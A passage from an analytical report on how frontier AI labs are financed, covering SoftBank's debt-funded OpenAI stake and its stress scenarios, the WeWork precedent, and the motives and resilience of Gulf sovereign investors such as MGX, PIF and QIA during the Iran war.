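This protects the lenders from having to sell shares in a private company after a crash, but it means SoftBank must find cash just when its main investment is doing badly. Earlier talks had stalled over how to value the shares, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). A public listing would make the shares easier to value and to borrow against, but a daily price could also trigger a demand for cash much sooner than occasional funding rounds would.

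### If OpenAI's value halved

At the March price, SoftBank's whole stake is worth about $110 billion. If the price halved, SoftBank would book a loss of about $55 billion, roughly three times its record first-half profit of 2025. Its total gain of $45 billion on OpenAI would become a loss of about $10 billion. OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by about two-thirds from November's higher figure to reach that level.

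SoftBank's main measure of its debt is the loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. It aims to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. In August, the broker XTB (2026) put the ratio at about 13% and SoftBank's holdings minus its debt at about 70 trillion yen. This implies holdings of about $495 billion and net debt of about $64 billion. The table adds $20 billion to both for the July and October payments to OpenAI, assuming that SoftBank borrowed the money and that XTB's figures came from before July. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

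| | Before | OpenAI halves | Other holdings also fall by a third | Other holdings fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stake | 110 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Other holdings | 405 | 405 | 270 | 203 |
| Net debt | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 16% | 18% | 26% | 33% |

A fall in OpenAI's value alone would leave SoftBank well within its limits. But many of its other holdings, including Arm, also depend on demand for AI, so they would probably fall too. The ratio can move quickly. It stood at 20.6% in December 2025. When an analyst asked Goto in February what the company would do if the ratio approached 25%, he answered that SoftBank Group had not changed its financial policy.

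SoftBank also leaves loans backed by particular assets out of its official ratio, and subtracts the same amount from the value of its holdings (SoftBank Group, 2026). If the $15.9 billion it raised through such loans in 2025 is still outstanding, including it would raise the ratio in the third case from 26% to about 30%.

The loan tied to OpenAI's shares could cause trouble well before the ratio does. Suppose, using invented terms, that the agreement names shares worth $25 billion and requires SoftBank to add cash if the loan exceeds half their value. If the shares fell 50%, to $12.5 billion, they would support only $6.25 billion of the $10 billion loan, and SoftBank would have to add $3.75 billion. If the agreement instead required full repayment, SoftBank would need $10 billion. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* puts SoftBank's cash position at 2.3 trillion yen,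 or about $14 billion, and the company's policy is to keep enough cash to repay at least two years of maturing bonds. It could meet the demand, but it might have to sell assets in a falling market.

SoftBank's shareholders have already shown how they might react to a slowdown. On September 14, 2026, its shares fell by as much as 13%, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development over the weekend. AI stocks fell worldwide that day (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also ruled out a public offering in 2026. The banks had lent SoftBank more than the $10 billion it asked for, but they did so the week before, so the loan is little evidence of how lenders would respond to a slowdown.

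### OpenAI as a tenant

OpenAI is also the long-term tenant of SoftBank-backed data centers in Texas and at SB Energy's site in Ohio. In July 2026, SoftBank Group and its telecom subsidiary set up a neocloud called SB Neo, and the group was working to secure 10 gigawatts of power.

The rent is an outside benefit because SoftBank will earn it whether or not its OpenAI shares rise. But SoftBank will wait much longer for rent than a cloud provider waits for sales, since the first phase in Ohio isn't expected to begin until 2028. Until then, SoftBank's data center business will mainly need money, and it can lose money before a tenant moves in, as the $3.7 billion loss on equipment shows.

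If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose both its investment and a major tenant. Nvidia's guarantee would cover only part of the lost rent in Ohio. SoftBank therefore has a reason to keep OpenAI going while it builds, much as Microsoft has a reason to keep its own data centers in use. Unlike Microsoft, SoftBank doesn't have a large, profitable software business to pay for this.

### What Son wants

SoftBank says it aims to maximize the value of its holdings minus its debt over the medium and long term, which is a financial investor's goal. Son also has a personal interest in that value. He directly owns 17% of Vision Fund 2, according to *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains*.

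When SoftBank announced its $30 billion investment, Son expressed "strong conviction" in OpenAI's growth and said the money would help in "advancing our own ASI strategy". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. SoftBank has bought chip, robotics and data center companies for this strategy, and by February 2026 it classed more than 60% of its assets as oriented towards ASI.

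Those businesses would gain if OpenAI's success increased demand for AI, but most of that gain doesn't depend on owning OpenAI shares. Arm can sell chip designs to the companies that build for OpenAI whoever funds it, so SoftBank's stake probably adds little to Arm's sales. The leases are more likely to depend on the stake, because OpenAI might have chosen another landlord if SoftBank had not been such a large investor. SoftBank paid the same announced price in March as the round's other investors, so the price is not evidence that it paid extra for these benefits.

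SoftBank looks more like a return-seeker with unusual beliefs than like Amazon or Nvidia. Such beliefs can have the same effect on a lab as an outside benefit. Suppose a lab offers shares for $10 billion that will be worth $20 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who gives it a 40% chance values the shares at $8 billion and refuses. If Son believes the chance is 50%, he will pay the $10 billion even if he expects no sales or rent.

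A supplier has less reason to overpay for a stake in a customer when its products are scarce. Son's reason is optimism, which such a shortage doesn't weaken and which might even survive a slump that ended a chipmaker's profits. However, he invests with other people's money, and his lenders may not share his view of OpenAI.

The banks that lent SoftBank up to $40 billion without collateral have not really had to judge OpenAI so far, because they could rely on everything SoftBank owned, including Arm. SoftBank thus turns ordinary bank loans into risky equity in a lab that banks might be unwilling to fund directly on the same scale. This supports the view that such money prolongs the race. It also supports the view that the funding is fragile, since a fall in Arm's shares could limit what SoftBank can give OpenAI even if OpenAI were doing well.

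### What SoftBank did with WeWork

WeWork leased office buildings and rented out desks and rooms in them. In 2017, SoftBank and its first Vision Fund agreed to invest $4.4 billion in the company. Late in 2018, Son planned to invest about $16 billion more, but he cut this to $2 billion after technology stocks fell and the fund's Saudi and Abu Dhabi backers objected. The smaller deal, in January 2019, still valued WeWork at $47 billion, although the company had lost about $1.9 billion in 2018.

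Public investors refused to pay anything close to that. WeWork withdrew its public offering in September 2019, and a month later SoftBank agreed to a rescue of up to $9.5 billion, mostly in loans. In April 2020 SoftBank backed out of one part of the deal, a $3 billion purchase of shares from existing holders, and later settled for a smaller purchase. But it kept supporting the company and helped restructure its debts as late as spring 2023. When WeWork went bankrupt that November, SoftBank had lost more than $11 billion on the shares and stood to lose some of its loans as well.

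SoftBank supported WeWork for more than three years after public investors had turned it down, though SoftBank had no important product to sell to WeWork. Sunk costs may explain much of this, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Son later admitted that the investment was a mistake. The case suggests that an investor can prolong a company's losses without being strategic. It also suggests that outside backers can restrain Son, since their objections helped to shrink the 2019 investment.

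SoftBank was able to rescue WeWork almost alone, but a rescue of OpenAI would need other investors or much more borrowing. If OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 had all been cash, SoftBank's $14 billion would have covered losses at that rate for less than four months.

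## What Gulf governments want from their AI investments

Unlike SoftBank, the Gulf states can invest in AI labs without borrowing, and they may want things that a company has no use for. One interpretation is that they want income for when oil earns them less. Another is that they are using their investments to gain advanced technology, American protection and international standing. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies", but it adds that the idea of AI as protection is untested.

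A profitable stake in an AI lab can also earn a government goodwill, so Gulf governments may be investing for both reasons. The two explanations differ on whether a government would pay more for a lab's shares than they are worth.

### MGX as a fund manager

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is highly political on paper. The emirate's government council for AI set it up in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets*. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother.

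Yet MGX raises money the way a private asset manager does. It closed its first fund in July 2026 with commitments of $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and other large institutions. In the statement Reddy reports, MGX gave the investors' home regions but no names or amounts, so some of the "outside" money may belong to neighboring governments with similar aims.

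Outside investors don't necessarily discipline a state, and they can make political favors cheaper for it. Suppose Abu Dhabi wants to please Washington and has the fund pay $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion. If outsiders own 60% of the fund, they bear $1.2 billion of the $2 billion loss, while Abu Dhabi gets all the political benefit.

MGX has legal and financial reasons to limit political investments that lose money. A fund manager normally has a legal duty to all its investors and earns a share of the profits, so bad deals reduce its own income. MGX also needs to raise more money. It aims to manage more than $100 billion and invest up to $10 billion a year, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*. Pension funds that lost money on deals made to serve Emirati foreign policy would presumably stay out of the next fund. Abu Dhabi can still make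 loss-making political investments through Mubadala, which it owns outright.

The fund can also serve policy without losing money by choosing the good investments that the government likes best. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists Khazna, an Emirati data center company, among the fund's holdings. The fund's investors are therefore helping to pay for infrastructure the government wants at home, and they may profit from it.

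So far the returns look excellent. MGX reported a gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake but did not publish what the stake cost. Anthropic's share price had roughly quadrupled since the February 2026 round, based on the higher of the two published share counts. If MGX had bought its whole stake in that round, it would have invested about $7 billion, but it bought some shares earlier and some later.

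In October 2026 MGX's board discussed using some holdings to pay investors back early, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). A government that held the shares for influence would be reluctant to sell them, whereas an asset manager eventually has to. But the discussion didn't commit MGX to selling, and it bought more Anthropic shares a month later.

MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and has owned shares in SpaceX since xAI became part of it. Varghese reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's March round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. Co-leading required relatively little money from MGX, since Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the total. Backing rivals spreads an investor's risk, but it also suits a government that wants to be on good terms with every lab, so MGX's holdings don't favor either explanation.

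### What the UAE gave for its chips

The UAE's first concession for American chips was to give up Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 the United States effectively barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both had close ties with Chinese technology companies, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, had worked closely with China's Huawei. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that December, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and, as Vandenbroeck describes, began to remove its Huawei hardware.

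Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, taking a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security. As of November 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE through 2029, including its investment in G42, and had licenses to ship chips to its own data centers there.

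Investment became a condition of access to American chips in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which The Cipher Brief describes as the largest outside the United States. Press reports said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to keep the chips from reaching others, and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to get far more computing power than the previous administration's rules would have allowed.

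Stargate UAE is the part of the campus built for OpenAI. G42 is building 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. A gigawatt of AI computing costs very roughly $50 billion including chips, so matching this project in the United States would take about as much money as MGX's whole first fund. The UAE can bring in lenders and other investors to cover part of that.

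Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department authorized chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. In November 2025, the department approved exports of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, Peng Xiao welcomed the approval and promised that G42 would "continue to match in the U.S." what it built in the UAE.

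This is the best evidence that Gulf money buys access, but the promise concerned data centers in the United States. MGX's part in the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American company, plainly helps to keep that promise. Buying shares in Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't obviously count, unless the lab spends the money on American data centers. The UAE's data center investments may therefore have high additionality, while its lab shares probably have much less.

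In July 2026 the United States went further and let the UAE government and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, import advanced AI chips without a license (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The Commerce Department also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX. The two companies' license-free status expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If they haven't become American companies by then, they have to apply again.

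Just Security says this gives G42 nearly unlimited access to American AI technology and criticizes the administration for asking for so little. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, warns that press accounts have exaggerated the change, because the exceptions still require the department to approve each recipient by name. Just Security is closer to the truth about G42 itself, at least until April.

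The rule cites more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States. That figure presumably includes much that is only promised, since the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), instead stresses defense ties and support in the war with Iran. Investment was one of several things the UAE offered, and it may not have been decisive.

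Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which suggests the government cares more about having chips and data centers in the country than about owning a national champion. Just Security estimates that, even on fairly conservative assumptions about wartime costs, a new data center in the UAE would now earn less than one in the United States. If the UAE keeps building anyway, it either expects peace or wants something other than a financial return.

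### The Trump family's businesses

MGX has a documented business link to President Donald Trump's family. It paid for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, issues the token. Issuers of such tokens invest the dollars they receive and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year until the holder cashes in the tokens.

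In January 2025, days before the inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, the Wall Street Journal reported a year later. MGX was not the buyer. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 rule corrupt. She said the president's financial disclosure showed he had made $263 million in connection with the stake, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

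World Liberty denied that the sale had anything to do with chip policy. Trump said he hadn't known about it and that his sons handled the business. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said MGX had chosen to use USD1. The article that reported Warren's charges found no evidence in the rule itself that these dealings had influenced the department.

The chip approvals followed the purchase, the break with Huawei and the investment pledges, and the 2026 rule followed the UAE's help in the war, so the order of events doesn't show which of these mattered. If the crypto deals did help, which nobody has shown, they would weaken the case that Abu Dhabi needs to overpay for lab shares, because a $500 million investment would already have secured the same benefit as a $2 billion loss on a lab.

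### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has tied its investments to projects at home more openly. Three months before Humain announced its $3 billion investment in xAI, the two companies announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia for xAI. Humain also talked of buying 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, far more than the United States approved in November 2025. Just Security reports that Humain's executives gave few specifics about their plans on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, and that Saudi officials now talk more about using AI than about training new models.

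Qatar looks more like an ordinary investor. QIA added to its Anthropic stake in the May 2026 round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, although Anthropic's own list of investors does not include QIA. QIA's AI subsidiary has planned a $20 billion venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. In 2025 Qatar obtained an American security guarantee, which Semafor describes as non-binding. Qatar's shares in AI labs explain the guarantee less well than the attacks on its territory that preceded it and the fact that Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region.

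### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

Anthropic was wary of Gulf investors for longer than its rivals were. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. A Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares that year, but the seller was the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so Anthropic received none of the money.

*Leaked Memo*, a WIRED article (Robison, 2025), published parts of a July 2025 memo to staff in which Dario Amodei changed course. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and wrote, "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." He described the competition among labs for Gulf money as a race to the bottom. He argued that Anthropic had failed to persuade the industry to stay away from the Gulf, so it would be at a disadvantage if it alone refused.

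Dario Amodei thought Gulf investments in Anthropic would probably enrich dictators. He called this a real downside, but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, because he had argued publicly that democracies should control powerful AI. He also worried that investors could gain soft power by holding out the prospect of money in later rounds. He proposed seeking narrow, purely financial investments, seeing how much Anthropic could raise without other concessions, and refusing if investors asked for more. He still opposed putting the largest training centers in the Gulf.

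The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei was explaining an uncomfortable decision to his own staff, not promoting the company to investors. It shows that the head of a leading lab believed return-seeking investors elsewhere might not supply enough money for the lab to keep up, and that rivals' willingness to take Gulf money had pushed him to take it too. Both points support the view that such money speeds up the race.

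Later events support it less. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, and QIA was one of about twenty investors it named. MGX co-led the next round and bought into the one after that, but by then financial investors were offering Anthropic huge sums. Amodei may have been right about Anthropic's position in July 2025, when its run-rate revenue was about $4 billion, but not have foreseen how fast that revenue would grow. His condition also seems to have held, since no Gulf data center or other concession is known to have come with these investments.

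### What studies of sovereign funds found

Economists have looked for political motives in much larger samples of state investments. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) covers 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds in which politicians took part in management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to profits, and those prices then tended to fall. The funds with outside managers bought into cheaper industries, where prices tended to rise.

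*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases of listed companies' shares by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial institutions, all made between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose on news of both kinds of purchase, but less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, the companies that sovereign funds had bought into had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth. The gap in share price gains was wider when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under tight government control bought a larger stake, which suggests that shareholders feared political interference. An earlier version of this research put more weight on the idea that state funds avoid challenging managers because they fear a political backlash.

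MGX only partly resembles the funds in either study. It has a national security adviser as chairman, like the funds that did badly, but it also answers to outside investors. Its stakes in the labs are small and mostly abroad, so the preference for home investments can explain its investment in Khazna but not the one in Anthropic. Neither study covers private companies growing as fast as the labs.

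Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar's results on prices may matter more here than their results on home investments. A politically run fund that buys what is already expensive could overpay for a stake in an AI lab without planning to gain chips or allies. The lab would get the same extra money, and the fund's managers might sincerely believe they were seeking returns.

### What the labs gave in return

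A lab that takes Gulf money and then builds in the Gulf gives the investor's government something that an ordinary shareholder wouldn't get.

| Lab | Gulf investors | Known project in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE |
| xAI | Humain, MGX, QIA | 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia |
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA | None |

MGX's investments in Anthropic are the hardest to explain as an attempt to buy influence. It invested repeatedly, at the same announced valuations as financial investors, in a lab whose chief executive had told his staff to refuse anything beyond a financial deal. OpenAI gives Abu Dhabi much more, but it might have come to the UAE without MGX's money, because the country offered cheap energy, a willing builder and the American government's approval. The Saudi deal with xAI looks most like an exchange, since the same state company invested in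 the lab and agreed to host its computing.

The terms suggest that Abu Dhabi mostly wants returns from its lab shares and seeks access through data centers and diplomacy. If so, MGX is less likely than a chipmaker to keep funding an unprofitable lab for some other benefit. Spending on computing in the Gulf itself is the most likely to exceed what returns justify, and it helps whichever labs are allowed to use that computing.

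MGX's investments after April 2027 may show whether it was buying lab shares to secure chips. If the Commerce Department lets G42's license-free access to chips lapse then and MGX keeps buying at the same pace, chips were probably not its motive. If MGX instead withholds money from American labs it would otherwise have funded, its investments were more closely tied to chip access than the published terms show.

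## Whether Gulf funds would keep paying in an AI downturn

To keep funding a lab through a slump, a fund must have money to spare and still want the shares. Gulf funds are among the few investors rich enough to do this, but they may have little reason to support a lab that keeps losing money.

The Iran war has tested the first condition. It began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran then struck its Arab neighbors and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. The Gulf states' income fell while their spending on defense and repairs rose. The second condition is harder to judge, because the funds have not yet suffered large losses on AI.

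### What each state can afford

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to almost $44 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $5.7 trillion that Gulf state funds manage, according to The National, but more than Mubadala, the most active Abu Dhabi fund, has ever invested in a year across all industries. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, less than OpenAI lost in that quarter. The Gulf could afford to cover losses of this size, but only if its rulers put far more of their savings into AI than they do now.

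The table compares the four richest states, in billions of dollars. The investment figures come from Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* and include other digital projects, so they overstate spending on AI.

| State | Funds | Total assets | AI and digital investment in 2025 | Pressure on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad | About 1,785 | 12.9 (Mubadala only) | Balanced federal budget for 2026 |
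| Kuwait | Kuwait Investment Authority | More than 1,000 | 6 | Deficit of 31.9 in 2026–27 |
| Saudi Arabia | PIF | 906 | No comparable figure | Deficit of 50.6 in 2027 |
| Qatar | QIA | 580 | 4 | About 20 a year of lost gas revenue |

Total assets are a poor guide to what a fund can spend in a crisis, because it can't sell a port or a stake in a private company quickly at a good price. Abu Dhabi is also strong in assets it can sell quickly. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), its largest fund, keeps most of its money in listed shares and bonds. If ADIA could sell half of its $1.1 trillion within a few weeks, it would raise enough to cover OpenAI's losses for about 12 years. It also has virtually no domestic investments to support, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. But Abu Dhabi backs the labs mainly through MGX, so ADIA's wealth would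 help them only if the emirate's rulers redirected it.

Abu Dhabi can send some of its oil by pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait has no such route, but its budget deficit equals about 3% of its fund's assets, so a 5% return would more than cover it. A longer halt in exports would cost more. After Iraq invaded in 1990, Kuwait spent roughly $85 billion of its savings on the war and on rebuilding. None of the three labs has named Kuwait's fund as an investor.

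Qatar has much less room to keep paying. Iranian strikes knocked out about 17% of its capacity to export liquefied natural gas, and repairs could take up to five years. A Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the listed holdings of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) at about $85 billion. They would replace the lost revenue for just over four years if the fund spent them on nothing else. Alhurra's *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts* reports that the government cut some departments' budgets by up to 30% and foreign aid by about 85%. In *Is the war reshaping Qatar Investment Authority's strategy?*, Azad Zangana of the consultancy Oxford Economics told EnterpriseAM that Qatar might need money in a year or two that it once expected to need in 50 years. He expected QIA to sell listed shares and bonds first, and private holdings only if shipping stayed blocked for months.

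Saudi Arabia's PIF is larger than QIA but probably has less free cash for its size. Tim Callen, a former head of the International Monetary Fund's mission to Saudi Arabia, estimates in AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* that the fund lost 4.4% on its assets in 2025. Much of its earlier growth came from the government, which gave it shares in the oil company Aramco worth around $320 billion. Those transfers have stopped, and PIF increasingly borrows to pay for new investments. It owed nearly $200 billion at the end of 2025, or 21% of its assets. According to The Economist's *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026), the consultancy Bain considers 10% to 15% typical for a large state fund.

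### What the funds did during the war

Four of five Gulf funds kept up their earlier pace of investment from March to May, while QIA fell behind. Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state-owned investors, counted almost $26 billion of investments by the five funds in those months and saw "no sign of slowdown (yet)", as quoted in Hancock (2026), *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's...*.

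These early figures are weak evidence, since large deals take months to negotiate. Global SWF's managing director, Diego López, said many of the deals had probably been in the pipeline before the war. The later figures are better evidence. Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of the year, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Almost half of the money went to the United States, some of it to funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI.

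Global SWF forecasts that Gulf funds will invest $136 billion in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* that this would make it their second-busiest year. But the same consultancy had called $126 billion a record for 2025, which would make $136 billion the highest total, so it must have revised its figures or changed which funds it counts. To meet the forecast, the funds would also have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, over 50% more than in the first. A few huge deals could supply much of that without helping any AI lab. For example, PIF, QIA and L'imad planned to put roughly $24 billion into the film company Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery.

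QIA's slowdown was mild for a fund whose government had lost so much income. It spent about $1.2 billion a month through May, 14% less than in 2025 but about three times its 2024 average. *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* (Warner and Martin, 2026) reports that the fund was still investing in mid-October as government revenue fell. Qatar's finance minister had said in May that the fund was "there to assist if needed", in a discussion published by the Milken Institute (2026), but the government apparently had not needed enough of its money to stop it from investing.

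PIF has shifted most clearly toward investing at home. In April its governor announced that international investments would fall from 30% to 20% of the total. If that applies to the whole portfolio at its present size, PIF would hold about $90 billion less abroad. The war probably didn't cause this change, since PIF had already cut its US-listed holdings from 62 companies to five during 2025, although it may have moved some of those shares to other companies it owns.

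More recent reports of share sales also need careful reading. PIF's US-listed shares were worth $29 billion at the end of September, 23.5% less than three months earlier, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). Part of the fall came from the video game company Electronic Arts no longer being counted, presumably because PIF and its partners had bought the whole company. PIF still held $23.25 billion of shares in SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI.

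By late November the Saudi position had worsened. Houthi forces, Iran's allies in Yemen, hit PIF's headquarters twice in less than a week, and the government published a budget with a $50.6 billion deficit for 2027. *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026) describes PIF as reluctant to put in more cash. The fund had borrowed €2.8 billion from 25 banks, and it sold 49% of Humain to Aramco on November 1. Aramco was to put $2.6 billion into Humain in 2026, so the new money for the state's AI company was to come from another state company. *Saudi wealth fund takes its capital pitch to Wall Street* (Martin, 2026) reports that PIF had also pitched to Blackstone and Carlyle in September to fill its funding gap.

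Abu Dhabi showed no such strain in its AI investments. MGX bought into both OpenAI's November round and Anthropic's public offering. So after nine months of war, the labs' main Gulf backer was still willing and able to pay, while PIF was seeking money from outside investors.

### Why the war is a poor test of an AI slump

The war cut the funds' income while their AI investments were doing very well. Weber, Sriram and colleagues (2026) noted in *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* that AI valuations stayed near record highs in September even though Gulf oil exports had fallen by half or more. MGX already had a large paper gain on Anthropic when it bought more shares in November. A slump would wipe out such gains, and we can't tell from the war how the funds would behave without them.

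Higher oil prices also limited the loss of income. If a state's exports halve but the price rises by 60%, its oil income falls by only 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). If a world recession instead cut the price by 40% and left export volumes unchanged, its income would fall by 40%. An ordinary period of cheap oil could therefore hurt Abu Dhabi more than the war did. Qatar, by contrast, lost both its shipping route and part of its plant, so once it can export normally again, it might cope better with cheap gas than it did with the blockade.

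A crash could also stop a fund from buying even if it had cash. Many investors limit how much of their portfolio can be in private companies. A fund with $70 billion in listed shares and $30 billion in private stakes, for example, might be at a 30% limit. If its listed shares fell by 40% and it marked its private stakes down by 10%, the private stakes would make up 39% of the portfolio. The fund would then have to stop buying private stakes or change its rules. It might still buy shares in Anthropic, which is listed, but refuse to join a funding round for OpenAI.

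### The bank stakes of 2007 and 2008

Gulf investors have put money into a troubled industry before. In November 2007, when American banks were losing heavily on mortgages, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) bought $7.5 billion of Citigroup securities. The securities paid 11% annual interest and had to convert into shares in 2010 and 2011, at a price of at least $31.83 each. By then Citigroup's shares traded at around $4, so ADIA's were worth about $1 billion. Even with roughly $2.5 billion of interest, ADIA had lost more than half its investment. ADIA accused Citigroup of misleading it and sought over $4 billion in arbitration, but lost.

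Kuwait's fund did much better with the same bank. It invested $3 billion in Citigroup in January 2008, swapped its preferred shares for ordinary ones at a far lower price in 2009, and sold them that December for $4.1 billion, before the bank had fully recovered.

Gulf investors set tougher terms as the crisis deepened. In autumn 2008, investors from Abu Dhabi and Qatar agreed to supply up to £5.8 billion to Barclays, which wanted to avoid a rescue by the British government. In return, they received notes paying 14% a year and rights to buy more shares. An Abu Dhabi state company that had taken over the emirate's part of the investment sold its shares about seven months later, at a profit of roughly £1.5 billion. Qatar stayed invested much longer, and QIA still held a stake in Barclays in June 2026.

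Oil had fallen to less than half its July peak when the Barclays deal was announced, so cheap oil alone did not keep Gulf investors away. But they had just earned record sums, and a few weeks of low prices had barely reduced their savings. They soon had to spend at home too. Abu Dhabi put more than $4 billion into its own banks in early 2009 and lent its neighbor Dubai $10 billion that December.

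Credit Suisse is a less encouraging example. Saudi National Bank, whose largest shareholder is PIF, bought almost 10% of the Swiss bank in late 2022 for about 1.4 billion francs. In March 2023 an interviewer asked the Saudi bank's chairman whether it would put in more if Credit Suisse needed cash. He said "absolutely not", mainly because a stake above 10% would bring extra regulation. Credit Suisse's shares fell by as much as 30% that day, UBS agreed to take it over within the week, and Saudi National Bank lost most of its investment. Saudi Arabia had earned a great deal from oil in 2022, so it could have put in more. A lab that depended on one well-known Gulf backer might face the same danger, since other investors would read a refusal as a judgment on the lab.

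The comparison with banks is limited because an investor in a failing lab has much less reason to count on a public rescue. Governments kept Citigroup alive, and investors in Barclays could expect Britain to step in if their own money wasn't enough. The lab would also probably need new money every year, while one large sum may be enough to get a bank through a panic.

### Two forecasts and four outcomes

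Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in the spring of 2026 that the war might reduce Gulf investment in American technology companies. In *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, she argues that budget deficits, repairs and defense would draw the funds' money home. AI companies would then have to borrow more, which investors already disliked. Meta's shares, she notes, fell by more than 20% in a week after it announced a $30 billion debt issue in October 2025. She sees no equally large replacement for Gulf money, because state investors in Japan, Norway and Singapore are smaller or invest differently. But she does not expect the flow to stop, since the Gulf states usually earn more abroad than they spend there.

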